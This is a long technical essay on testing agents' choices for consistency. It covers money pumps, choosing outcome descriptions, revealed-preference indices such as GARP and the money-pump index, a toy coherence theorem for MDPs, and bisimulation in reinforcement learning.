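One argument for coarse outcomes comes from money pumps, in which an agent pays for a series of trades that leaves it where it started, like the circle of taxi rides. Redescribing the outcomes doesn't protect Maurice from a money pump. He will pay to swap mountaineering for Rome, and then Rome for home. When someone offers him mountaineering again, staying home becomes cowardly, so he pays to go mountaineering. Broome considers this unfair, like stealing a man's shirt and selling it back to him. Filipović answers that the trader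 needs no special knowledge or other unfair advantage.

For the index, the rule would be that no label may mention the rejected options. This is easy to apply, but it gives Maurice and Herb the same score, 0.5, although only Maurice has a reason most people would recognize. Filipović accepts such cases and gives up the idea that every rational agent must have transitive preferences. For example, a person who takes the first acceptable option can have cyclic preferences without ever trading around the cycle. Filipović also cites a review of more than 100 studies, which found no evidence that money pumps had exploited people who violated the axioms. A low score on a coarse list is therefore weak evidence that anyone could exploit the agent.

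### Taking the last apple

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that determining whether choices are consistent requires referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms. In one of Sen's examples, which Bossert and Suzumura (2008) discuss in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, a dinner guest sees one apple left in the fruit basket and politely takes nothing. If the basket held two apples, the guest would take one.

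Without further distinctions, the graph has an arrow from "nothing" to "apple" and one from "apple" to "nothing". One split removes the cycle, so k = 1. If the starting list already separates the last apple from an apple that isn't the last, k = 0. The guest's score therefore depends on whether the list may treat "taking the last one" as a separate outcome.

There is a good case for allowing the distinction between taking the last apple and taking one of several. It depends on the menu, as Maurice's does, but taking the last apple leaves an empty basket, which the next guest can see without knowing what anyone considered or turned down. Maurice's living room looks the same whether he gave up Rome or the mountains. An observer could therefore allow any distinction that is visible in the result of the choice.

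This rule fails for an arbitrator in an example from Luce and Raiffa, retold by Bhattacharyya and colleagues. The arbitrator picks a settlement partly by how far each party falls short of the most it could have obtained. If some settlements become unavailable, the shortfalls change and the arbitrator picks a different one. This is a sensible way to arbitrate, but the shortfalls depend on settlements that nobody adopted, so they aren't visible in the result.

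In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays home when the acquaintance offers cocaine as well. Bhattacharyya and colleagues separate cases like this, where the menu provides information, from cases where the agent cares about the menu itself. The person here is worried about the kind of house it is, which an observer can describe without mentioning the menu. The observer must also record what the person knew. As Bossert and Suzumura explain, an invitation to tea alone could lead to tea in a house with cocaine or tea in a house without it, and the second offer removes that uncertainty.

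Bossert and Suzumura leave the outcomes in the apple example unchanged and instead remove from each menu whatever a social norm forbids. When one apple remains, "nothing" is the only permissible option, so that choice adds no arrow to the graph, and there is no cycle. But any list of forbidden options counts as a norm in their framework, although they don't claim that every such list is desirable. A norm that forbids everything the agent didn't choose would remove every arrow, so any behavior would again pass the test.

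The framework also assumes that the agent never breaks the norm. Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that a guest who would leave the last pear might still take the last mango after five years without one. If "taking the last one" is part of the outcome, the guest can weigh it against the pleasure of eating a mango.

### A limited set of motivating features

The economist Franz Dietrich and the philosopher Christian List start from features instead of outcomes in their theory of reason-based choice. An apple might be large, red, the last one in the basket, and on offer at a dinner party. Only some of these features motivate a particular agent, and the agent ranks options by the combination of motivating features they have. Two options with the same combination count as the same. A short list of features is therefore enough to describe all the options, including those on menus the observer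 hasn't seen yet. A description that lists particular occasions, such as "home on the third, seventeenth and forty-second occasions", can't be used to predict what the agent will do on the forty-third.

In this theory, context can affect choices in two ways. A motivating feature can refer to the context, as "the last one in the basket" does. The context can also change which features motivate the agent. For example, someone might care about price at a work lunch and about taste on vacation.

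The second kind of change can make the theory fit any behavior. Suppose each of Maurice's options has one feature (being home, being Rome or being mountaineering), and he prefers any option with a motivating feature to any option without one. Suppose also that only "being home" motivates him when he compares home and Rome, only "being Rome" when he compares Rome and mountaineering, and only "being mountaineering" when he compares mountaineering and home. Then he always chooses the option he prefers. The same construction works for every agent, because it again sorts options into those the agent took and those it left. To prevent this, the observer must keep the motivating features fixed across contexts or state in advance when they change.

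### Distinctions that an optimizer might draw

Yudkowsky's argument for coherence suggests a rule that doesn't require a theory of good reasons. If agents become coherent because optimization processes such as training correct their losses, then a difference that no such process would detect creates no pressure toward coherence. Wei Dai therefore proposed putting two trajectories in the same block exactly when no optimization process is likely to distinguish between them in any way.

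This rule excludes Shah's construction. An optimization process is unlikely to favor one random sequence of robot twitches over another, so both sequences belong to one block. A utility function over the blocks therefore can't rank the sequence that happened above the one that didn't.

Shah had already agreed with a similar idea, that nobody would ever build an agent with such odd preferences, but noted that it rests on empirical facts about humans or about the processes that build agents. One reply in the discussion of Dai's proposal added that anyone who relies on such facts gains little by also using coherence arguments.

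A measurement may rely on empirical facts if the observer states them, but these facts are hard to establish. If one laboratory trains a robot to reproduce a certain random sequence as a memory test, the observer must count that sequence as a separate outcome for every robot. The observer also has to know which systems are optimizing something, which is close to what the index is meant to measure.

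Merging the sequences doesn't give the twitching robot a low score either. If everything it chose or rejected is in the same block, its graph has no arrows and therefore no cycles, so its splitting count is 0, the same as the commuter's. The observer should also report how many choices produced an arrow, because a count of 0 means little if almost none did.

### Letting the goal define the states

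*States as goal-directed concepts* (Amir, Niv and Langdon, 2024) derives an agent's states from its goal, whereas the usual order is to define the states first. For example, a hungry person sorts objects by whether they are edible, while a cold person sorts the same objects by whether they give heat. Formally, an experience is a sequence of observations and actions, and a goal is a preference relation over probability distributions of experiences. A ≽ B means that the agent finds distribution A at least as desirable as distribution B. If A ≽ B and B ≽ A, the two distributions belong to the same telic state (from the Greek *telos*, "goal"). The agent can ignore any difference within a telic state because it doesn't matter to the goal.

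This is an excellent way to choose a description if the observer knows the goal. Otherwise it is circular, because the observer needs the goal to define the telic states and needs the states to find out whether the agent has a goal. Guessing the goal doesn't help, because every behavior fits some guess. For example, if the observer guesses that the twitching robot's goal is to twitch exactly as it did, there are two telic states, one for that sequence and one for everything else, and the robot has reached the better one.

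When Amir and colleagues infer goals from behavior, they avoid the circle by choosing the relevant features themselves. In their data, rats smelled an odor and then poked their noses into a left or right well for sugar water. In each block of trials, one well gave a larger amount or a shorter wait than the other. Amir and colleagues scored each rat's record of length N as

[β₁(big − small) + β₂(short − long) + β₃(right − left)] / N,

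where the words stand for the number of big and small amounts, short and long waits, and right and left pokes. For each rat, they found the weights β₁, β₂ and β₃ that made the score as high as possible, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1.

This method assigns a goal even to a rat that chooses at random, because if some weights give a negative score, reversing their signs gives a positive one. Amir and colleagues therefore compared the real rats with simulated ones that chose wells at random. The real rats had significantly larger weights for amount and waiting time, but not for side. The result depends on the choice of these three features. A rat that strictly alternated between the wells would poke left and right equally often, so the formula would not detect the pattern. Amir and colleagues acknowledge that their approach avoids having to explain states but still requires explaining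 where the sets of observations and actions come from.

Real agents also can't detect tiny differences. In *Learning telic-controllable state representations*, Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin (2024) treat two distributions as equivalent if their chances of success differ by no more than a threshold ε. This relation doesn't sort distributions into separate blocks, because it isn't transitive. With a threshold of 10 percentage points, a 50% chance is equivalent to 58% and 58% to 66%, but 50% is not equivalent to 66%. Their worked example instead uses fixed cutoffs for an agent that moves along a line and tries to end in one region and avoid another. The three telic states contain the policies that clearly favor the good region, those that clearly favor the bad one, and those in between. An observer who used cutoffs like these would have to set them in advance too.

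### Short descriptions

A complexity limit would allow only short descriptions. "Home when the alternative was mountaineering" is short, while an arbitrary set of occasions usually requires a long list. Suppose an agent could have stayed home on 100 occasions. There are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) ways to label each occasion as one of two kinds of staying home, but fewer than 2²¹ (about two million) descriptions of at most 20 bits. A 20-bit limit therefore excludes almost every labeling.

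How short a description is depends on the language. Shah's letter-"A" agent has a short description in English, but if the observer identifies actions by their physical effects, the same description may require a long list. *The choice environment, constraints, and rational procedures* (Oliva and Zahn, 2018) represents each way of presenting options to a person as a different language. In its example, an online store shows hard drives in pages of ten. "The first drive on the first page" is a short description in terms of the store's layout. If the observer describes drives only by brand and capacity, a shopper who always buys that drive may seem to follow no rule, unless the store sorts by one of those features.

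A theorem about program length limits this dependence. For any two general-purpose programming languages, a fixed program can translate one into the other, so the shortest descriptions of anything in the two languages differ in length by at most a constant. But that constant may be thousands of bits, so a 20-bit limit can allow a description in one language and forbid it in another.

A complexity limit also fails to exclude the worst description, which divides outcomes into "whatever the agent took" and "whatever it left." This description is short, yet it makes any behavior consistent. The observer therefore has to remove such phrases from the language, which means deciding which features may count. A complexity limit can only restrict how the observer combines those features.

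### Fixing the list in advance

None of these rules works in every case, so the practical solution is to list the allowed features before seeing any choices, and to report the result for several such lists. Someone who has already seen the choices can always find a feature that fits them. The table shows the splitting count k, the number of further splits needed, for three agents. Each row also allows the features in the rows above it.

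| Features allowed at the start | Dinner guest | Maurice | Herb |
|---|---|---|---|
| The option alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| What the choice leaves for other people | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Whether the agent avoided something frightening | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The full menu | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row contains no information about the agents, because every agent passes. The other rows show which distinctions each agent's consistency depends on. The table gives k instead of the score from 0 to 1 because the number of labels differs between lists.

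Bhattacharyya and colleagues explain that even when the observer lists in advance the features that may count, a cycle in the agent's choices doesn't prove that the agent chooses inconsistently. The list may instead have left out something the agent cares about. But the observer can test a promising feature on new choices. If the dinner guest refuses the last apple for the sake of the other guests, the guest should take it once everyone else has gone home.

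## Testing behavior for consistency under a fixed description

Once an observer has settled on a description, they can easily test choices from short menus by checking the revealed-preference graph for cycles. Budgets and time make the test harder. A shopper with $10 to spend faces a menu of infinitely many baskets, so the observer can't draw an arrow to each one. An agent that acts over time picks only its next step, perhaps to bring about something much later. Economists have had a test for budgets since the 1960s. For behavior over time, Wentworth and Lorell's toy coherence theorem provides a test that computes the merging count.

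### Choices under a budget

Suppose a shopper spends $10 a week on coffee and tea. In week 1, coffee costs $5 a pound and tea costs $10 a pound, and the shopper buys 0.4 pounds of coffee and 0.8 pounds of tea. In week 2, the two prices are swapped, and the shopper buys a pound of coffee and no tea. *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2021) uses this example with prices a tenth as high.

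| | Cost of week 1's basket | Cost of week 2's basket |
|---|---|---|
| At week 1's prices | $10 (bought) | $5 |
| At week 2's prices | $8 | $10 (bought) |

In both weeks the shopper could have bought the other basket for less money. The shopper therefore seems to prefer each basket to the other, which is a cycle.

Economists test a longer record by drawing arrows only between baskets the shopper bought at some point. If pₜ is the list of prices in week t and xₜ is the basket bought that week, then any basket x costs pₜ · x at those prices. The basket xₜ is revealed preferred to xₛ if xₛ would have cost no more than xₜ in week t, so that pₜ · xₜ ≥ pₜ · xₛ. It is strictly revealed preferred if xₛ would have cost less. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids any cycle of these preferences in which at least one is strict.

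Strictness matters because a shopper may be indifferent between two baskets that cost the same. If the other basket was cheaper, though, the shopper could have bought it plus a little more of something. GARP assumes that the shopper would always like a little more of something, so they must strictly prefer the basket they bought to the cheaper one. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) explains that any purchases would pass the test without an assumption of this kind, because a utility function that gives every basket the same number fits them all. That function corresponds to the description with a single block.

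In 1967 the economist S. N. Afriat proved that GARP is the only restriction that utility maximization places on such data. The purchases satisfy GARP exactly when there are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ such that

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ · (xₛ − xₜ) for all weeks s and t.

Here uₜ is the utility of week t's basket and λₜ is the utility of an extra dollar in week t. The inequality limits how good the other baskets can be. If xₛ would have cost $3 more than xₜ in week t, it can be better by at most the value of $3. If it would have cost $3 less, it must be worse by at least the value of $3. For the coffee and tea shopper, the two inequalities are

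u₂ ≤ u₁ − 5λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂.

Adding them gives 5λ₁ + 2λ₂ ≤ 0, which is impossible because both λs are positive.

When suitable numbers do exist, they provide a utility function that explains every purchase:

U(x) = the smallest value of uₜ + λₜ pₜ · (x − xₜ) over all weeks t.

This function has no increasing returns, meaning that further helpings of the same basket never add more utility than earlier ones. If purchases fit any utility function of someone who always wants more, they also fit one without increasing returns, so this kind of data can't show that a shopper's returns increase. A computer can find the numbers by linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities.

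The result still depends on what counts as an outcome. To adapt an example from Dziewulski and colleagues, suppose someone with $3 can buy only whole pieces of fruit. One day an apple costs $3 and a pear costs $2, and they buy the apple. The next day the prices are swapped, and they buy the pear. This violates GARP, but a person who likes both fruits equally and has no use for the leftover dollar might well do it. If they could have spent the dollar on something else, they wasted it both times. Whether the person is consistent depends on whether the outcome is "an apple" or "an apple and no change".

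### How large is the violation?

A yes-or-no test is too strict for most real data. *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) examines two years of supermarket food purchases by 494 households. Of these, 396 violated GARP, most of them only slightly. Economists have several ways to measure the size of a violation, and the coffee and tea shopper can illustrate three of them.

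To compute Afriat's efficiency index, also known as the critical cost efficiency index, the observer drops arrows where the other basket would have saved the shopper little money. An arrow stays only if the other basket would have cost at most a fraction e of what the shopper spent. The observer lowers e from 1 until GARP holds, and the index is the value of e at which the last violation disappears. The other basket would have cost 50% of what the shopper spent in week 1 and 80% in week 2. The cycle needs both arrows, so it breaks as soon as e falls below 0.8, and the index is 0.8.

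The Houtman–Maks index is the largest number of choices that are consistent with one another, often expressed as a share of all choices. The shopper's two choices contradict each other, so the observer has to discard one, and the index is 50%.

The money-pump index, which Echenique, Lee and Shum introduced, measures how much a trader could earn from the contradiction. The trader buys week 2's basket at week 1's prices for $5 and week 1's basket at week 2's prices for $8. The trader then sells the shopper each basket in the week the shopper wanted it, for $10 each. The profit is $7 on sales of $20, so the index is 35%. For a cycle of any length, in which the shopper bought each basket when they could have afforded the next one, the index is

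[the sum of pₖ · (xₖ − xₖ₊₁)] / [the sum of pₖ · xₖ],

where the basket after the last one is the first. In the supermarket data, Echenique and colleagues found an average of about 6%, or $12.80 of a typical household's $213 monthly food spending. Errors in the recorded prices could account for violations of this size.

An efficiency index of 0.8 means that, for some utility function, the shopper could never have bought anything better for less than 80% of what they spent. Economists often say that such a shopper wastes 20% of their income. Echenique objects that waste has to be measured against some goal, and no utility function fits this shopper's choices. If the goal is just to end up with the same two baskets, the shopper could have saved 35% by buying each in the other week.

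### When the measures disagree

The efficiency index doesn't measure how often contradictions occur. In another of Echenique's examples, Alice and Bob face the same alternating prices for ten periods. Each has two sets of tastes, spending 90% of the budget on one good under the first set and 90% on the other good under the second. Alice switches tastes only in the tenth period, while Bob switches every period. Both have an index of 0.8, because the index depends only on the worst cycle.

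The Houtman–Maks index does distinguish Alice from Bob. Nine of Alice's ten choices are consistent with one another, but only five of Bob's are. The money-pump index doesn't distinguish them if the observer averages it over contradictory pairs of choices, because each pair costs either person 30%, although Alice has five such pairs and Bob has 25.

Averaging the costs of cycles can make a shopper look more consistent after more contradictions. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) gives an example with three purchases. The first two form a cycle that costs 25%. The third creates two more cycles, which cost 12.5% and 20%, so the average falls to about 19%.

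The efficiency index and the money-pump index can also give opposite results, because the efficiency index depends only on the weakest arrow in a cycle, where the cycle breaks, while the money-pump index adds up all the arrows. In one version of a three-purchase cycle constructed by Echenique and colleagues, the shopper spends 10 cents, 10 cents and $1. In each of the first two purchases, the next basket in the cycle would have cost the same. In the third, it would have cost one cent. Lowering e even slightly below 1 removes the two ties and breaks the cycle, so the efficiency index is 1, a perfect score. The money-pump index is 82.5%, because the trader earns 99 cents on $1.20 of spending.

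The efficiency index ignores more arrows in longer cycles, so its shortfall is less correlated with the money-pump index. In the supermarket data, the correlation was 0.78 for cycles of two purchases, 0.63 for three and 0.52 for four. Echenique and colleagues stopped at four because 26 purchases can form about 4 × 10²⁵ different cycles. Kader later used random sampling to estimate the average over cycles of every length, and the results were close to those from the short cycles.

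Of the three measures, only the Houtman–Maks index applies directly to an AI agent that picks from plain menus, because the agent has no budget to shrink and pays no prices that a trader could exploit. *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024) uses the same index for survey answers because the index doesn't depend on the geometry of budgets.

Using the Houtman–Maks index with the splitting count helps to separate mistakes from missing distinctions. Suppose the guest who refuses the last apple attends 100 dinners, and only one apple is left at half of them. The observer has to discard 50 choices to make the rest consistent, but a single split removes every cycle. Now suppose someone ranks ten cities, compares each of five separate pairs 100 times, and makes one mistake on each pair. The observer has to discard only five of the 500 choices, but removing the cycles takes five splits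 out of a maximum of nine. Many discards and few splits suggest that the description leaves something out, and the reverse suggests noise. Neither number shows whether a random agent would have done as well. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (Crawford and Tian, 2026) proves that almost any purchases satisfy GARP when there are enough goods.

### Lotteries

An agent can avoid every cycle and still not maximize expected utility. Suppose an agent chooses $30 for certain over an 80% chance of $45, but chooses a 20% chance of $45 over a 25% chance of $30. The second menu is the first with both options mixed with a 75% chance of nothing, so the independence axiom requires the same choice from both. But the graph of these choices has no cycle, because its two arrows connect separate pairs of lotteries.

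To test for expected utility, the observer assigns unknown utilities to the prizes instead of the lotteries. Each choice then becomes a linear inequality. If the utility of nothing is 0, the first choice requires u($30) > 0.8 u($45). The second requires 0.2 u($45) > 0.25 u($30), which means u($30) < 0.8 u($45), so no utilities satisfy both.

A finer description also gives these inequalities a solution, if winning nothing after turning down a certain $30 counts as a worse outcome than simply winning nothing. The splitting count could be extended to lotteries by counting how many extra prizes the observer must distinguish before all the inequalities can hold.

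### Values over final states

For behavior over time, *A simple toy coherence theorem* starts with a deterministic MDP, in which the current state and action determine the next state. The agent acts until a fixed final time, and its action can depend on the time as well as the state. Only the final state gives a reward. If every final state gives the same reward, every policy is optimal, just as a constant utility function fits every purchase. The theorem identifies the policies that are optimal only in this trivial case.

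The proof works backward from the end. A state at an earlier time is worth as much as the best final state the agent can reach from it:

V(s, t) = max over next states s′ of V(s′, t + 1).

A policy is optimal exactly when it always moves to a next state with the highest value.

Suppose that at some time there are two places from which the agent could move to either X or Y. The policy moves to X from one place and to Y from the other. If the policy is optimal, the first move requires X to be worth at least as much as Y, and the second requires the reverse, so X and Y have the same value. Suppose the policy then leads from X to the final state F and from Y to the final state G. Because the policy is optimal, F is worth as much as X and G is worth as much as Y, so F and G also have the same value.

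If these equalities require F to equal G and G to equal H, then all three have the same value. The equalities therefore group the final states into classes of equal value. If there is only one class, the policy is optimal only when every final state has the same value, and the policy shows no preference among them.

If more than one class remains, the policy is optimal for some values that are not all equal. The agent's preferences between classes can't form a cycle, because a cycle would have forced those classes to be equal. The observer can therefore rank the classes and number them in that order, as in any graph without cycles.

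Suppose the taxi traveler can stay or ride to any of the three cities at each step, and the final state is the city they end up in.

| Policy | Final city when starting in San Francisco, San Jose and Berkeley | Classes | Merging count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to San Jose and stay there | San Jose, San Jose, San Jose | 3 | 0 |
| Leave Berkeley for San Francisco, otherwise stay | San Francisco, San Jose, San Francisco | 2 | 1 |
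| Never move | San Francisco, San Jose, Berkeley | 1 | 2 |

The second policy makes sense for someone who dislikes Berkeley and doesn't mind which of the other cities they are in. Wentworth and Lorell use the third to introduce the proof. Never moving doesn't fit a preference for one city, since someone with that preference would travel there from the other two. Always circling doesn't fit one either, because each starting city still leads to a different final city.

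The last column follows from the definition of the merging count, with the final states as labels. For each point in the process, an arrow runs from the final state that the policy reaches to every other final state it could have reached from that point. Two final states must have equal value exactly when paths of arrows lead both ways between them. The observer has to merge these labels, so the classes are the blocks that remain after merging.

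The theorem requires only that more than one class remain, which is a low bar. A robot that wanders aimlessly among 999 places but never drives off a cliff, the thousandth final state, would have two classes and therefore pass. Yet its merging count would be 998 out of a possible 999, because it avoids one outcome and is indifferent among the rest.

The observer also has to see what the agent does from many starting points. A traveler who starts in San Francisco and never moves has shown only that they choose San Francisco over the other cities, which is consistent. If the same traveler also stays put when they start in San Jose, the two choices contradict each other. An evaluator who watches an AI agent complete a task once may see no inconsistency because the run contained too few choices. Placing the agent in unfamiliar states provides more choices, but it may behave differently there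 than in normal use.

### Why value must lie at a distance

The theorem is nontrivial only because there are no rewards along the way. If there were rewards at earlier steps, the observer could repeat Shah's construction by giving the traveler who never moves a reward for each step without a ride, large enough to outweigh anything at stake later.

Wentworth and Lorell compare this to electric fields. Someone who can place charges anywhere can create any field, but in empty space, away from the charges, physics allows far fewer shapes. Similarly, coherence restricts what an agent does at a distance from the things it values. If a policy fails the theorem's test, an observer can still describe the agent as maximizing something, but mostly something close at hand, such as not having to take a taxi right now.

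For the index, the observer should therefore choose outcomes that come well after the decisions being tested. How long after is a judgment call. A test of final states will also miss any aim that concerns how the agent reaches them.

The argument doesn't require agents to be optimal. If the policy always comes within ε of the best value, then choosing X in one place and Y in another shows that the values of X and Y differ by at most ε. But these differences can add up. If F is within ε of G and G is within ε of H, then F and H can differ by as much as 2ε. The final states therefore no longer fall into neat classes, and the observer needs a cutoff to count them.

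### Uncertainty about the current state

A little randomness in the world is less of a problem. If a taxi sometimes breaks down, X and Y each lead to several possible final states. The observer can still write an equation, but it equates the expected values of X and Y, so the observer can't conclude that any two final states have the same value.

The proof fails if the agent is uncertain about its current state. It assigns each earlier state a value and assumes that an optimal policy moves to the best one available, which an agent can't do if it doesn't know where it is. Suppose a traveler who wants to reach San Jose has to choose between two unmarked platforms using a timetable that is sometimes wrong. They board the train to San Jose on Monday and the train to Berkeley on Tuesday. An observer who knows where the trains go sees a preference for San Jose and then one for Berkeley, and merges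 the two cities into one outcome, even though the traveler wanted San Jose both times.

To avoid this mistake, the observer would have to infer the agent's beliefs along with its values. The agent may also act just to gather or store information, for example by walking back to check the departure board or by writing down the platform number. Such an action may not change which final states the agent can reach, but it may still help the agent choose between them. Wentworth and Lorell leave this case open. This is also the usual situation for an AI agent, which may have to open a file to find out what it contains.

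### When the states leave something out

Sometimes the agent has a clear aim that can't be expressed in terms of the states. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, study rewards that depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. They show that for some sets of acceptable policies, no such reward gives every policy in the set the same total and every other policy a lower total.

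Their simplest example has two states and two actions, A and B, and the task is to take a different action in each state. Suppose the agent passes through each state once, whatever it does. If r₁ and r₂ are the rewards in the two states, the acceptable policies earn r₁(A) + r₂(B) and r₁(B) + r₂(A), and the unacceptable ones earn r₁(A) + r₂(A) and r₁(B) + r₂(B). The two acceptable policies together earn the same total as the two unacceptable ones, so the unacceptable policies can't both earn less than the acceptable ones.

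A more natural example is an agent on a grid that never changes direction during a run. On some runs it only goes north, and on others it only goes east. If the states are just grid squares, a reward that makes both kinds of run optimal must make north and east equally good in any square where the agent sometimes goes north and sometimes goes east. Zigzagging between north and east is then optimal too, so the reward doesn't explain why the agent never zigzags.

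*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that a set of policies is the full set of optimal policies for some reward if and only if it consists of every policy that chooses, in each state, from a fixed list of good actions for that state. The rule "always keep the same direction" excludes some combinations of these actions, so no reward on the squares can express it. A single policy that always takes the same action in a given state avoids the problem, because a reward can penalize every other action. The difficulty therefore appears only when the observer has seen the agent behave in several ways.

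Abel and colleagues also provide a test. For each policy, they calculate how often it takes each action in each state on average, counting later visits less. Multiplying these frequencies by the rewards and adding the results gives the policy's expected discounted reward, so requiring one policy to earn more than another is a linear inequality in the rewards. They only need to compare the acceptable policies with those that differ from one of them in a single action. Linear programming then finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists.

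They ran the test on random sets of policies in small environments. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no suitable reward, and failures became more common as the policies in a set became less alike. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without any one reward working in all of them. Testing an agent for one reward across several environments is therefore stricter than testing it in each separately.

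When the agent fails the test, it may have no stable aim, or the states may leave out something it cares about. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* (2022) proposes using the test to detect states that leave out too much. In the grid example, the observer can add the direction of the last move to each state and reward the agent for repeating it. This adds only one feature but creates up to 400 states on a grid of 100 squares, so the size of the change depends on whether the observer counts features or states.

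Another remedy is to keep the states and use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases, some combination of rewards picks out that set. But if the observer can add unlimited rewards, almost no behavior can fail the test, so the observer would have to count rewards just as they count splits.

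## Merging states: bisimulation and other state abstractions

States can also contain irrelevant details. A robot's camera records the color of the table along with the position of the arm, though only the arm may matter for the task. In reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn to act from rewards, researchers have long used state abstractions to merge states that differ only in such details. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent that has to walk down a wide hallway to an exit at the far end. Its distance from the side walls doesn't matter, so the squares at each distance from the exit can be merged. If the hallway is M squares long and N wide, this reduces N × M states to M.

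Researchers merge states so that an agent can plan or learn faster, and they judge a grouping by whether it still supports good predictions or good actions. The index instead requires a grouping under which the agent's choices don't contradict one another, and even a very predictable agent can make contradictory choices.

### Interchangeable states

Suppose a circular corridor has three positions. Walking leads from position 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 back to 1. The wallpaper is red or blue and never changes during a run, so there are six states. At each time step the agent can walk or stay, and it earns a reward of 1 for every time step it begins in position 3.

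The strictest rule for merging states is bisimulation. A grouping is a bisimulation if any two states s and s′ in the same block meet two conditions for every action a:

1. R(s, a) = R(s′, a), so the action earns the same reward in both states.
2. P(C | s, a) = P(C | s′, a) for every block C, so the action is equally likely to lead to each block from both states.

Here P(C | s, a) is the total probability of moving to any state in C, so the next states themselves may differ if they share a block. For example, walking on from position 2 leads to a red position 3 in a red corridor and a blue position 3 in a blue one. Grouping the six states by position puts these two states in the same block, so it is a bisimulation.

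The second condition is closely related to an older idea about Markov chains, which are like MDPs without actions or rewards. The mathematicians John Kemeny and Laurie Snell called a chain lumpable if merging some of its states gives another Markov chain. Suppose the weather is sun, drizzle or downpour. You can merge drizzle and downpour into "rain" if the chance of sun the next day is 40% after either one. If the chance is 60% after drizzle and 20% after a downpour, the forecast depends on which kind of rain fell, and the weather on earlier days may help you infer that.

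*Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) applied this condition to every action in an MDP. The name "bisimulation" comes from the theory of concurrent processes. In that theory, two processes are equivalent if each can match every transition of the other and the resulting processes are also equivalent (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012, *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*).

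A merger that breaks the second condition can make a long memory necessary. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Allen, Parikh and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two of four states share a block. From the current block alone, an observer gives one action a 50% chance of leading to another block, but an observer who also knows the previous block and action can predict the result with certainty. If the agent has repeated an action that keeps it in the block, the observer has to remember where the agent was before the repetitions, however many there were.

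Mozifian, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer*, trained a robot arm in simulation to ignore irrelevant colors. They varied the colors of the table and the background, and also trained the system to treat two images as similar if they led to similar rewards, both immediately and later. The system worked better in new settings, including on a real arm, than one trained only by varying the colors. They warn against changing the color of the target when the task is to reach a red one, because the color then affects the reward.

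### Splitting blocks until they are stable

Dean and Givan find the coarsest bisimulation by starting with large blocks and splitting them only when necessary. This procedure, known as partition refinement, has four steps:

1. Put two states in the same block if every action earns the same reward in both.
2. Look for an unstable block, meaning one whose states have different chances of moving into some block under some action.
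3. Split the unstable block into the largest parts within which those chances are equal.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every block is stable.

In the corridor, the rewards separate "at 3", which contains two states, from "not at 3", which contains four. The larger block is unstable because walking on leads to "at 3" from position 2 but not from position 1. The observer splits it, which leaves one block for each position. All three are stable, so the procedure ends without separating red from blue.

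Every split is necessary. If two states have different chances of moving into a block, and the observer divides that block further, their chances will still differ for at least one of its parts, because the chances of reaching the parts add up to the chance of reaching the whole. The two states therefore can't share a block in any bisimulation that keeps the starting distinctions. The splitting count, by contrast, allows a choice of splits, since dividing any one of Maurice's three options removes his cycle.

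The result does depend on the starting blocks. If every state earned the same reward, all six states would start in one block and refinement would never split it, so the coarsest bisimulation would be that single block. Dean and Givan note that a planner can start by separating states that satisfy the goal from states that don't. An observer who doesn't know the goal can instead start by separating states that differ in the features allowed in advance, and refinement will add the distinctions needed to predict those features.

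### Why there is only one coarsest bisimulation

There is always a single coarsest bisimulation because any two bisimulations can be combined into one that is at least as coarse as both. Suppose the corridor also has a carpet, which is either plain or striped and affects nothing. One bisimulation ignores the wallpaper and another ignores the carpet. The combined bisimulation puts two states in the same block if a chain of states connects them, where each state shares a block with the next in at least one of the two original groupings. For example, position 2 with red wallpaper and a plain carpet connects to position 2 with blue wallpaper and a plain carpet, which connects to position 2 with blue wallpaper and a striped carpet, so the combined bisimulation ignores both features.

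The combined grouping is also a bisimulation. Two neighbors in the chain share a block in one of the two groupings, so they have equal rewards and equal chances of moving to each block of that grouping. Each combined block consists of whole blocks from the first grouping, and also of whole blocks from the second, so adding up these chances gives the neighbors equal chances of moving to each combined block. Since this holds at every link, the two ends of the chain also have equal rewards and equal chances of moving to each combined block. A finite MDP has finitely many groupings, and combining all its bisimulations gives one that is coarser than all the others.

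Dean and Givan also prove that a unique coarsest grouping exists when the observer must keep or drop whole features, such as the color of the wallpaper. This helps an observer who has fixed a list of allowed features.

Combining two consistent descriptions, by merging any outcomes that either one merges, can produce an inconsistent one. For example, one consistent description of Maurice's choices splits the outcome "home", and another splits "Rome". Combining them undoes both splits and brings back the cycle.

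### Keeping less than the whole model

Bisimulation keeps everything a planner needs. Many planners start with a rough estimate f(s, a) of how good each action is in each state, and improve it with the Bellman update:

(Tf)(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max over actions a′ of f(s′, a′)].

Here s′ is the next state, and the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a grouping is a bisimulation exactly when this update never creates a difference within a block, meaning that if f is the same for all states in each block, Tf is too.

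The two blocks "at 3" and "not at 3" fail this test. If γ = 0.9 and f is 1 at position 3 and 0 elsewhere, then after one update walking on has value 0.9 in position 2 and 0 in position 1, although both positions are in the block "not at 3".

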